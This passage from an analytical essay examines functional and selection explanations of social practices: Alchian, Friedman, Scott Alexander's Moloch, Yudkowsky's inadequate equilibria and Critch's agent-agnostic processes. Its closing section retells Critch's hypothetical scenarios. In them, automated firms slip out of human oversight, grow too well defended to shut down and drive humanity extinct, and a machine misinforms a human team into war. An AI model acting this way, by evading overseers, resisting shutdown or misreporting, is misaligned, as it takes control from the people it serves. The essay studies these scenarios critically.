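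Some of these histories can be refuted by showing that a thing doesn't do what people say it does, since it then can't have spread by doing it. For example, if companies buy a technology and leave it unused, its efficiency doesn't explain why they bought it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that sociologists often conclude from this that the companies wanted to look respectable, but they add that an unused rule may also protect powerful people from blame or lawsuits. Suppose a company's rules require a human to review each decision of its AI system, but its staff approve everything without reading it. The rule would do nothing for safety, but it might last for years because it was useful in court.

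An **isolated causal mechanism** is a model of why a general type of practice would tend to arise in many different circumstances, rather than an account of how any actual practice arose. The philosopher David Lewis showed in this way how people who need to coordinate will settle on some convention, such as driving on one side of the road, though his model can't predict which side. In a model by Strang and Macy, organisations that imitate successful ones adopt worthless management fads. Such models give up historical accuracy to make clear exactly what leads to what, and what would have happened otherwise. They usually have little direct evidence behind them, so their proponents have to show that they are consistent, fit what is known in neighbouring fields, and do better than rival models. An AI story can be a respectable argument of this type about what would happen in a world with certain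 features, but somebody still has to show that ours is such a world.

**Functional analysis** explains a system's capacity by describing what its parts do together. For example, a ship's crew and instruments can together work out the ship's position from its speed and course. The analyst has to describe the capacity correctly and identify real parts that carry out each activity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa object to the suggestion that families and whole nations also navigate in this way in trying to anticipate where they will stand in society. That description attributes more to the parts than they could be doing. Someone who tells an AI story in which "the economy" has a capacity to get rid of human labour also has to identify the parts that carry it out.

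The fourth form explains **goal-directed processes**, and requires showing the thermostat's three parts: the goal, the monitor and the effector. Functional equivalents are no longer an objection, since such a process typically uses whichever means is available. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa apply this to Marx's capitalists. Capitalism has no goals of its own, and a factory owner's private wishes don't matter much, because competition bankrupts owners who don't pursue profit. The owners' behaviour therefore shows persistence and plasticity whatever they personally want.

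Processes of this sort are hard to detect in data. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter, so an observer would find almost no correlation between the boiler and the temperature, and might conclude that the boiler had no effect. To find the effect, they would have to switch the boiler on and off at random. Similarly, if a law required human approval for large loans and lenders quickly found ways round it, their profits would hardly move. Profits would also hardly move if the law had cost lenders nothing in the first place, so an economist couldn't distinguish the two cases from profit figures alone and would have to look at what the lenders had changed.

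## When competition can do the work of an agent

Economists faced a version of Elster's question when they assumed that firms maximise profit. Managers seldom do the calculation that textbooks describe. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) mentions a long controversy that began in 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. If managers don't maximise profit on purpose, economists need another reason to expect firms to behave as though they did. Some economists argued that competition eliminates the firms that behave differently. This is a functional explanation with a feedback loop, since a profitable habit earns the money that keeps the firm, and so the habit, going.

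### Survival without a plan

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain, because each action then has a range of possible results. One investment may bring more profit on average than another but also a greater risk of a large loss, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two is the maximum. A firm's survival depends on the profit it ends up making, which has to be positive but needn't be the largest possible. A firm can earn a positive profit by being better than its actual competitors.

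Alchian used an imagined example to show how much selection could explain without anyone planning it. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict that only the people on it will still be travelling after a while. We might call those people far-sighted, though they were only lucky. If the petrol then moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed their route.

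He concluded from this that asking managers for their reasons can miss the effects of competition. Suppose wages rise and every manager tells a researcher that he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour even though no firm has changed anything. By the same reasoning, interviews with bank managers can't rule out that competition is removing people from lending decisions.

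But survival is weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm may last a century by luck, and we can't tell whether it did without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took.

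Alchian didn't think real firms act at random. He added imitation and trial and error to his model, and proposed that in an economy imitation works like heredity, innovation like mutation, and positive profits like natural selection. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, including "conventional" mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets. They also make mistakes when copying, some of which turn out to be improvements.

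### Acting "as if"

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the bolder claim that firms behave *as if* they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose whatever brought the highest expected returns. He compared them to an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that he did the relevant mathematics in his head. Nobody believes that he does, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get roughly the same result some other way.

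Friedman believed this partly because of selection. A firm might act out of habit, by chance or for any other reason. If its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximiser would have done, it prospers and gains the means to expand. Otherwise it tends to lose resources, and only money from outside can keep it in business. He put even more weight on the many times economists had used the assumption without its predictions failing, though he admitted that this record was hard to document.

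The two arguments don't support the same conclusion. Suppose lenders have tried three ways of processing a loan, which cost £10, £9 and £8, and nobody has tried a fourth, which would cost £5. Selection among these lenders can bring the industry to £8 but not to £5. Alchian wrote that competition selects from the actions people try, not from some set of perfect ones. He also doubted that trial and error would find the missing method. He compared trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can climb higher.

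### What has to stay the same

The economist Sidney Winter argued in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that for selection to do what Friedman wanted, other conditions must also hold, chiefly that firms' habits persist, successful firms expand, and their environment stays stable for long enough.

Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from "random chance", but selection can't make a behaviour more common if chance decides it afresh each time. Suppose each lender tosses a coin every January to decide whether people will check its loans that year. The lenders that dropped their checkers last year may well have grown, but they are no more likely than other lenders to do without checkers this year. Alchian's example works only because each traveller stays on the same road.

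Profitable firms don't automatically expand either. The owner of a profitable restaurant may spend the profit on holidays and never open a second one. If the best-run firms stay small, the others can carry on beside them indefinitely. A profitable habit then helps the firm that has it survive, but doesn't become more common.

The environment also changes, sometimes because a habit has spread. A lender that replaces its loan officers with an AI system may gain a large advantage. Once most lenders have done so, interest rates on loans may have fallen, the AI supplier may have raised its price, and experienced loan officers may have become cheap to hire. The practice might then no longer be an advantage. Elster makes a similar argument about institutions that can't keep up with changes in their surroundings, but here the competitors cause some of the changes themselves.

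Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, built many of these points into simulated economies. Their firms rely on past experience but also search for alternatives, so the theory combines Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. Selection favours profit maximisers in some models of this type, but that result depends on the model's conditions, which may or may not hold in a particular industry.

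### How fast a practice spreads

Whether the environment holds still for long enough depends on how long selection takes, and simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Divide an industry into types of firm, and let each type's growth factor be its size next year divided by its size this year, so that a type growing at 5% has a growth factor of 1.05. Then:

*next share of a type = its present share × its growth factor ÷ the average growth factor*

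In symbols, x′ᵢ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄, where xᵢ is the share of type *i*, wᵢ is its growth factor, and w̄ is the average growth factor, weighted by the types' shares. Biologists use the same equation for variants in a population.

Suppose that lenders without human checkers grow by 5% a year and lenders with them by 4%, and each type starts with half of the market. The average growth factor is 1.045, so after one year the faster type's share is 0.5 × 1.05 ÷ 1.045, or about 50.2%. The ratio of the faster type to the slower one grows by a little under 1% a year (1.05 ÷ 1.04), so it doubles about every 72 years. If the faster type started with 1% of the market instead, it would take about 480 years to reach half.

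The equation holds for any two groups that grow at different rates, whatever the reason, so it can't show that dropping the checkers caused the faster growth. But it does show that a steady advantage of one percentage point is too weak to transform an industry within a manager's career.

Exit speeds up the shift. If 5% of the slower type's business also closes each year, and none of the faster type's does, the ratio doubles about every 11 years instead of every 72.

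Imitation can be much faster. Suppose nobody exits, but each year lenders with a tenth of the slower type's business copy the faster type. The faster type then goes from 1% of the market to more than half in seven years. It would also take seven years if the two types grew at the same rate, so almost all of the spread comes from copying. The cost advantage matters only if it is why lenders copy. Organisations often copy to look legitimate, so rapid adoption is poor evidence that a practice is efficient.

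A takeover transfers a whole firm at once, so the buyer doesn't have to win its customers one by one. Takeovers may also change how managers behave at firms that nobody has bought. But firms of a type with 1% of the market can't buy much of the other 99% unless outside investors lend them the money, so takeovers may speed up the type's spread mostly in the later stages. The buyer also isn't always the better-run firm, and may just have had more cash.

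Rents also slow selection. A firm may earn a rent, meaning income beyond what it needs to stay in business, because it holds a patent, owns the only good site or has loyal customers. It can then afford an expensive habit for as long as the rent lasts. Friedman discusses the hypothesis that employers discriminate by race or religion more where there is more monopoly. On this hypothesis, an employer's own prejudice makes no difference in competitive industries, where discrimination is significant only if other employees or customers care about the race or religion of the staff. The same should be true of an employer who simply likes having people around, and this could be checked. If competition is what removes human staff, they should last longer in protected industries than in competitive ones, except where customers or colleagues want them.

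Subsidy is the outside money in Friedman's argument. In the example, a tax credit that raised the growth of lenders with checkers from 4% to 5% would stop the change in market shares. Regulation can do the same by making a practice more expensive. It can also ban the practice, which removes a variant, or require licences that keep newcomers out. The lenders would still compete on everything else, but these measures change which of them grow, and a small difference in growth is easy to cancel.

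### When profit maximisers go bankrupt

A firm can also fail *because* it maximises profit. Dutta and Radner (1999) prove this in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* for a model in which a firm's earnings are partly random. An entrepreneur starts with some capital, which grows with earnings and shrinks with losses. He can pay money out to himself and his investors, and the firm goes bankrupt when the capital reaches zero. Profit here means the expected total of all payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

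Keeping money in the firm protects it against a run of losses but delays payouts. The more capital the firm already has, the less it gains from each extra pound, so a profit maximiser pays out everything above a certain level of capital. The firm's reserve therefore never rises past that level. In any long enough stretch of time there is some chance of a run of losses that wipes out the reserve, so such a run is certain to come eventually, and the expected time until bankruptcy is finite.

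A more cautious owner can escape this. In the simplest version of the model, average earnings are *m* a year, their variance (a measure of how much they fluctuate) is *s*, the owner takes out a constant *w* a year, and the firm starts with capital *y*. If *m* is greater than *w*, the probability that the firm never fails is

*1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)*

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose that a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a variance of 0.8 (in millions of pounds squared), and that the owner takes out £800,000. With a starting capital of £2 million, the firm has a 63% chance of surviving for ever, and with £4 million an 86% chance. (The inputs are again invented.) The cautious owner's reserve tends to grow, so a bad year becomes less and less dangerous.

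In Dutta and Radner's model, investors would fund such an owner even when they could fund a profit maximiser instead, provided that firms differ in how productive they are. If investors can get £1.20 in expected value for each pound elsewhere, a firm that could generate £1.50 can promise them £1.20 and keep the rest as a reserve. Only firms that can just match the market return have to maximise profit to raise money. This conclusion holds unless all competitors can copy the best firm instantly.

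Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter in every period and show that the share of profit maximisers among surviving firms falls towards zero. This reverses Friedman's argument, but the decline may take a very long time. Suppose that ten profit maximisers enter each year and last 20 years on average, and that one firm enters each year that will never fail. The number of maximisers settles at about 200, and the permanent firms take two centuries to catch up. The theorem shows that we can't infer from a firm's survival that it maximises profit, but it is little help in predicting which firms will dominate in the next 20 years.

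The model also leaves out takeovers and competition for customers, as opposed to investors. Dutta and Radner concede that the threat of a takeover may limit how much cash owners hoard, because a firm with large reserves is an attractive target. Their results on competition for customers were only preliminary, and suggested that it neither guarantees the survival of profit maximisers nor makes their failure certain. They also mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to outnumber the profit maximisers, but the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth, so the maximisers lose if success is measured by number of firms but not if it is measured by wealth.

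### Efficient producers and popular producers

Economists have also studied which producers survive. Much of the earlier work found that more productive ones did, but it generally measured productivity by revenue, because data on the number of goods produced were hard to get. Revenue depends on prices as well as efficiency. Suppose that two bakeries each spend £1,000. One makes 1,000 loaves and sells them for £1.50 each. The other makes 800 but can charge £2 because its neighbourhood has no other bakery. The first bakery is better at making bread, but the second looks more productive in the accounts because it takes in £1,600 rather than £1,500.

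Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided the problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. They found that producers with higher *physical* productivity, who get more goods out of their inputs, tend to charge lower prices, while producers with higher *revenue* productivity tend to charge higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand each affect survival, but they are linked to prices in opposite directions, so a measure based on revenue partly hides both effects, and earlier studies had therefore underestimated them.

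This study is better evidence for selection than Alchian or Friedman offered, since it concerns actual producers and separates two reasons why they last. A producer can survive because people want what it sells, even if others make it more cheaply, so the study doesn't support the idea that markets select for efficiency alone. A lender with human staff might have higher costs and still do well because borrowers want to speak to a person. The study isn't evidence about any particular way of running a firm, including AI decision-making.

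### What a selection claim has to specify

Someone who explains a practice by competition first has to list the variants that firms have tried. Alchian pointed out that how common a practice becomes depends on both the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried, and one can be high while the other is low. If no lender has seriously tried AI decisions with light human supervision, the success of lenders that use AI without supervision shows only that they beat the old method.

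Anyone making the claim also has to identify **what is retained** from one year to the next. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), who build on Nelson and Winter's work, look for it in the habits and routines of firms. A routine can outlast the people who follow it, and can spread when a firm opens a branch or a rival hires its staff. But if a lender rents its AI system from a supplier that replaces it every few months, the lender's habit of following the system's decisions may persist while the decisions change completely. Selection could then explain why lenders defer to AI systems but not what those systems decide, unless there is also selection among the AI systems, which would need its own account of what persists.

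**Success** needs a definition that doesn't depend on the result. It might mean staying open, growing, paying investors or attracting customers, and the bankrupt profit maximisers show that a firm can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. If "the fittest" just means the firms that remain, the claim is as hard to refute as the Marxist explanations that Elster complained about. A definition such as low cost per loan makes the claim testable, because lenders with low costs might turn out not to grow.

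Finally, selection has to be fast enough to outpace the forces working against it. Suppose the two types of lender again grow at 5% and 4%, but each year 1% of the faster type's business goes back to human checkers, perhaps after a lawsuit or a scandal. The faster type then grows by 3.95% a year, just under the slower type's 4%, so it loses market share even though its costs are lower. To predict that it will take over, one has to show either that its growth advantage is larger than this or that lenders who drop their checkers rarely bring them back.

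## Moloch: dilemmas, selection and a name for both

Economists used selection to explain how firms could behave sensibly even if their managers didn't. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to intelligent beings in general, asking whether selection through long competition would preserve anything that people value.

Bostrom tells two stories in which competition removes things people value. In one, people upload their minds into computers, and engineers learn to run parts of a mind separately. An uploaded accountant who rents an arithmetic module when she needs one works more cheaply than a colleague who does his own sums. Modules replace other abilities in the same way, until the economy consists of standard modules doing business with each other, and perhaps nobody in it is conscious any more. In the other story, minds stay conscious but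 give up whatever earns nothing, such as humour, art and friendship, and spend their lives working.

These are scenarios and not forecasts. They depend on several conditions, which Bostrom discusses:

1. No authority is strong enough to set rules for everybody. Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton, and it could be a world government or a very powerful AI system.
2. Beings with the traits we value do worse than rivals without them.
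3. The rivals can appear and multiply fast enough for the difference to matter.
4. The losers die out, and don't just become a smaller share of the whole.

Art and humour may not be a handicap. People may have evolved them partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake, in which case they will last as long as showing off is an advantage. Bostrom replies that future minds may have easier ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them. Biological evolution has been too slow to catch up with modern life, so people today are nowhere near maximising their number of descendants. If they were, far more men would donate to sperm banks. Minds made of software could copy themselves quickly, so selection could act on them faster.

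The fourth condition is easy to overlook. A community that grows by 1% a year while everyone else grows by 3% will eventually make up a negligible share of the economy, but it will still get richer every year as long as nobody takes its property.

Bostrom argues that if all the conditions hold, only a singleton could prevent the outcome. It could stop the rivals from appearing, or use taxes and subsidies until lives worth living had the economic advantage. A country that tried this alone would fall behind the others. The argument is a functional explanation of a possible future, with selection as its feedback loop. It doesn't require anyone to want the bad result, and Bostrom is clear about what would make it false.

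### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Ten years later, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this kind of competition "Moloch". He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for what is wrong with modern civilisation. Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and answers "Moloch". He talks about the system as an agent to bring out how unlike an agent it is, and doesn't believe that a demon causes everything.

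His clearest example comes from an older essay against dogmatic libertarianism, which he reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it and earn $700 each.

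A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. One farm's waste now enters the water, so Steve earns $999 a month and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start switching off their filters too. Once four hundred have done so, the farms without filters earn $600 and the farms with them earn $300. Steve is now worse off than when everybody filtered, so he asks the other farmers to sign a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999, and the others start switching off their filters again.

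Suppose that *k* of the other farms run without a filter. A farm then earns 700 − *k* with its own filter on and 999 − *k* with it off. Switching the filter off therefore earns the farm an extra $299 a month, whatever *k* is. But it costs the other 999 farms a dollar each, so the farms together lose $700 a month for each one that switches off. The two lenders faced the same dilemma with their human checkers, except that here there are a thousand players instead of two.

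Every step has an intentional explanation. Steve and every farmer after him switch off their filters because they want the money. The dirty water does nothing to keep the filters off, because it lowers a farmer's profit by the same amount with or without a filter. So, as with the lenders, there is no feedback loop for a functional explanation to cite. The farmers in the story do copy Steve because he is doing well, which is a form of selection, but any farmer who compared the two profits would switch off without having heard of Steve. Bankruptcy also plays no part until late, because filter users only start to lose money once more than 700 farms have switched off.

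Alexander's own solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. He argues that dividing the lake among private owners wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. But his figures also allow a gentler solution, a binding contract that lapses unless all thousand farms sign. The original pact failed because it took effect without Mike. Under this contract, if Mike refused, the lake would go back to a thousand polluters and he would earn nothing, so he would do better to sign and earn $700.

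A pact can be profitable even if only some farms join. If *m* farms filter and the rest don't, each member earns *m* − 300, so the members of any group larger than 300 do better than if nobody filtered, although the farms outside the group do better still. Someone would have to enforce the contract, which supports Alexander's view that the solution needs force somewhere, but a court could do it.

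### Sorting the other cases

The fish farms are the third of fourteen cases in *Meditations on Moloch*, and Alexander thinks one principle unites them. In a competition over some X, people can sacrifice another value for more of X, and those who refuse "die out". This describes selection, so it doesn't fit the lake, where the farmers change their behaviour and nobody has to die out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, summarises all fourteen as situations where people get caught in bad equilibria. That fits the lake but not cancer, the ninth case, since a cell doesn't choose anything.

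Several of the cases are dilemmas like the lake. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up in the same houses with less time at home. Countries spend on missiles because their neighbours do. In a "dollar auction", the two highest bidders both have to pay but only the higher one gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents and been outbid will lose 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so they bid again. Each bid makes sense at the time, and people can end up paying $10 for a dollar.

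Cancer is an example of selection, because a cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its neighbours, until the body dies. Another example is Alexander's imaginary rats, who live on an island so crowded that some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, though no rat decided that art should disappear. The feedback loop is complete as long as young rats stay in the sect they were born into.

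That last condition matters a lot, as another of Alexander's examples shows. The Quiverfull movement consists of Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they started with 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. On those assumptions, the figure is about 57%. But according to one of their own articles, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement lost children at that rate, which its supporters hope to avoid, each couple would leave only 1.6 members behind, and after three generations the movement would be down to about 1% of the population, assuming that nobody joins from outside.

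Some cases mix the two mechanisms. Alexander describes a garment manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would put him out of business if he did. Keeping wages low because he foresees this is an intentional response to a dilemma, while going bankrupt after raising them is selection.

People can also be stuck for a different reason. Alexander imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must kill anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. Everybody obeys, though they all hate it. If they all stopped on the same day, no one would have a reason to start again, whereas on the lake Mike would switch his filter off the next morning. So a single well-publicised change could be enough to end the shocks. Alexander's examples of universities and scientists look similar. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics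 on her own gets duller results than her rivals, but she would happily adopt them if everyone did.

Alexander gives no mechanism of either kind for Las Vegas. He looks down on the city from a tall building at night, finds it both glorious and shameful, and sees Moloch. He lists some causes, including uneven gambling laws and a quirk in how the brain handles rewards. But he doesn't say who is competing with whom, or describe an agreement they can't reach that would make all the gamblers and casino owners better off. The builders wanted money and the visitors wanted to gamble. The result may be a terrible waste, as he thinks, without a trap having caused it.

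### Four restraints

If competition destroyed everything that didn't help people compete, art and friendship would have disappeared long ago. Alexander raises this problem himself and names four things that have held competition back.

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" gives four reasons why competition hasn't reduced everyone to subsistence. The first is excess resources. When a whale carcass sinks to the bottom of the sea, the first creatures to find it live in plenty until others arrive, and Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who doesn't feed his slaves gets less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point. The third is that firms have to please people to win. A coffee plantation will lose its customers if its coffee tastes too bad, and its workers if wages fall too far. The last is coordination, which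 includes laws, guilds and students who shun cheats.

These can serve as scope conditions, which tell us where a theory applies, though they might look like excuses for a theory that has failed. Each corresponds to something the mechanisms need. Because of physical limits and customers' wishes, a sacrifice may not bring an advantage, and without one there is neither a dilemma nor selection in favour of the sacrifice. Excess resources are like the rents that let a firm keep an expensive habit, and coordination changes the payoffs.

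They only do so if we can check them before we know the outcome. If a writer finds an industry that treats its workers well and concludes that it must have resources to spare, the theory can't fail, any more than the Marxist explanations that Elster criticised. The writer could avoid this by measuring profit margins before looking at how each industry treats its workers.

The restraints can also fail because of one another. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* describes a company, Wanda's Widgets, with a million customers who each pay it $100 a year. It makes an extra $10 million by doing something they all find horrible. Its only rival charges $150, so a customer who leaves pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100, which she won't notice. She will stop only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and each of them would rather let the others do it. The customers' shared wish doesn't restrain the company because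 they are in a dilemma of their own.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the restraints. A robot that picks coffee more cheaply than a person removes the plantation's need to attract workers. Beings that can copy themselves use up spare resources as fast as they appear. Either forecast could be right without the other. He is less sure about technology's effect on coordination, which the internet might help. But he thinks people couldn't coordinate against a superintelligent machine, so he hopes for one that shares human values and can suppress all its competitors. This is Bostrom's singleton again. An all-powerful ruler might look worth the risk if the danger is selection with no limits, but a treaty might be enough if the danger is a dilemma between a few companies.

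### Yudkowsky's list of mechanisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human rationality, tried to replace the single name "Moloch" with a list in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In his main example, American hospitals fed babies through a vein with a mixture in which all the fat came from soybean oil, which has too little of a fat that babies need. He cites a trial on babies who already had liver damage, in which 12 of the 49 given soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant, compared with 3 deaths and 1 transplant among the 42 given fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the United States could provide the better mixture, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

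Nobody wanted babies to die. Yudkowsky puts the causes of such failures into three groups. First, sometimes the people who decide aren't the people who benefit. A bigger trial would have helped to settle the matter, but scientists get little credit for confirming someone else's finding. Second, sometimes people can't recognise good information. A doctor who raises a true alarm about babies sounds much like hundreds of people raising false ones, just as a buyer can't tell an honest used-car dealer from a dishonest one. Third, sometimes everyone is in an equilibrium that nobody can leave on their own. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists have to publish there, even if they think the journals reward the wrong work.

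The groups call for different remedies, which the name "Moloch" doesn't distinguish. If credit is the problem, a prize for confirming results should produce more trials. If the problem is that nobody knows whom to trust, the prize won't help much, because the public still won't know which trials to believe.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has a proper feedback loop. Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there. The site persists because of its effect, which is to attract people who attract more people. A better site could open and stay empty. This is a functional explanation with a visible mechanism, which the lake example lacks.

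Yudkowsky says that the groups in his list are somewhat arbitrary, and admits to squeezing ordinary cognitive bias into the one about information by sleight of hand. If the groups can stretch that far, they can be made to fit whatever failure occurs. The list is also better at explaining why a bad arrangement lasts than how it began. Soybean oil got into the mixture because early doctors thought of fat as a single substance, and Craigslist started by recruiting buyers and sellers in San Francisco. No general theory of bad equilibria would have predicted either event.

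### Objections to Moloch as an explanation

One complaint is that the name Moloch takes the place of political economy. A post on a sociology blog, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, objects that people with this worry avoid the subject of capitalism. Its example is an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark explains the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by saying that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". According to the post, he sometimes uses the word to mean competition between capitalist firms, and at other times uses it almost mystically, attributing people's destructive motives to Moloch.

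This criticism of Alexander is only partly fair. He says capitalism is a big part of what he means but not all of it, and neither an arms race between states nor a tumour is a market. He also credits Marx with understanding very well that competition can force employers to do things they would rather not do.

But the objection does point to a problem that the fish farm example hides. All thousand farms are identical, so they all lose together and nobody has an interest in keeping the lake dirty. Real cases are seldom like that. One of Alexander's fourteen examples is corporate welfare, on which he says the US government spends about $100 billion a year although almost nobody defends it in principle. He explains it by politicians competing for donations. That may be right, but the companies that get the $100 billion are not trapped, because they want the money and pay to keep it coming. "Everyone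 hates it" is false here, and a story without villains leaves out the people who gain. Naming the group that benefits, as Elster insists, would have avoided this mistake.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%. In the lake example, suppose a farmer counts every dollar his neighbours lose as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter costs them $999, which he counts as about $50, and saves him $299, so he still switches it off. He would have to care roughly six times as much to keep it on. If the lake had 6,000 other farms instead of 999, though, five cents would be just enough, because switching off the filter would hurt more people.

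The 95% could also mean that one farmer in twenty is kind and always filters. Then fifty farms run their filters while 950 don't. The selfish farms earn $50 a month each because the kind ones filter, and the kind ones lose $250 a month until they go bankrupt. So kindness can dissolve a dilemma if people are kind enough, but once losses close farms, selection removes the kind farmers first. Whether the optimist or Alexander is right depends on which mechanism is at work.

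Others object that the idea is one-sided. One critic answered Alexander with a parody in which a second ancient god, Mot, stands for lack of technology and is responsible for every disease without a cure and every city without mile-high towers. Looking for a force that keeps cures from us would be silly, because everybody starts without them and finding them is hard work. The critic thinks the same is true of cooperation. Courts and limited companies were inventions too, so a failure to cooperate doesn't need a special cause. Las Vegas might even be a triumph of cooperation, since thousands of people turn up there every day and do their jobs properly.

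This seems right about the looser uses of the word. It doesn't apply to the lake example, where the farmers had cooperated and then stopped because each could gain $299 a month by doing so. But anyone who uses Moloch to explain everything also has to explain why so much cooperation survives, and the four restraints explain this only if someone has measured them.

### What the name is good for

The best defence of the name is that it helps people notice problems that are nobody's fault. A reader who recommended Alexander's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault, and that having a single word for this had changed how they saw it. This is useful because someone who has understood the lake example will look at overfishing or an arms race and ask what each party would gain by stopping alone, instead of looking for someone to blame.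 Elster wanted social scientists to ask the same question when he recommended game theory.

The same word also covers the rats, but there the question gets the wrong answer, because no rat could gain or lose by understanding its situation. It covers the country with the electric shocks, where one announcement would fix the problem, and corporate welfare, whose beneficiaries will fight to keep it. People who learn to see all of these as one thing may try the same remedy for all of them.

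"Moloch" is a label for a kind of outcome that people bring about together and would mostly prefer to avoid. In each good case, the explanation comes from something else Alexander supplies, such as the $299 or the slightly lower death rate among rats without art. One can test a sentence about Moloch by removing the word and checking whether a figure like that remains. Tegmark's remark that Moloch is tricking us into a race for AGI fails this test until somebody adds what a company would lose by slowing down and who would take its place.

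## Critch's agent-agnostic processes and the demand to say what drives them

On 31 March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post describing how competing companies might cause human extinction. It reminded more than one of his peers of Moloch, but Critch wanted more than a name for the outcome. He thought that something keeps such processes going, and that anyone who hopes to prevent the outcome should look for it.

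A RAAP is a process that tends to play out whichever agents (people, firms or AI systems) carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, which makes the walk robust. The people in front choose the route and the others follow, but who is in front keeps changing, which makes the walk agent-agnostic. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to stop one person from going. He thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might likewise not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all of them face.

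The walk is easy to understand partly because everybody in it wants dinner. Each walker knows where the restaurant is, notices when she has fallen behind, and can walk faster. If they lost their appetites, the walk would end. In Critch's AI stories nobody wants the final result, so something other than a desire for it has to drive the process.

### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. Firms that don't do this fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry automate their managers, and some automate their chief executives. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with each other, in materials,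 construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they need nothing from outside the group. Critch calls this group the production web. One of its firms also builds automated software engineers, and within a few years most of these firms have retired their human workers on generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

At first people do well. Goods are so plentiful and cheap that nobody can prove harm in court, since antitrust cases depend mainly on consumer welfare. But the firms pay each other in digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and even their own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories, which the firms defend too well for anyone to shut down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and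 machines don't, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells three more versions. In one, coding software comes first and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow richer, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, a company releases free software for automated bargaining to get people to use its digital currency. By day 150, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company. In the second year they cover the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. In all four versions automation increases, human control declines, and people die out.

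He also tells a war story in two versions. Two countries watch each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. In one version a machine retaliates after a false alarm, and in the other a human team retaliates because the machine has misinformed it. The policy of answering threats with threats is the same in both, so Critch thinks better alarms would make the war less likely but would leave an essential cause in place.

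### Two descriptions of one catastrophe

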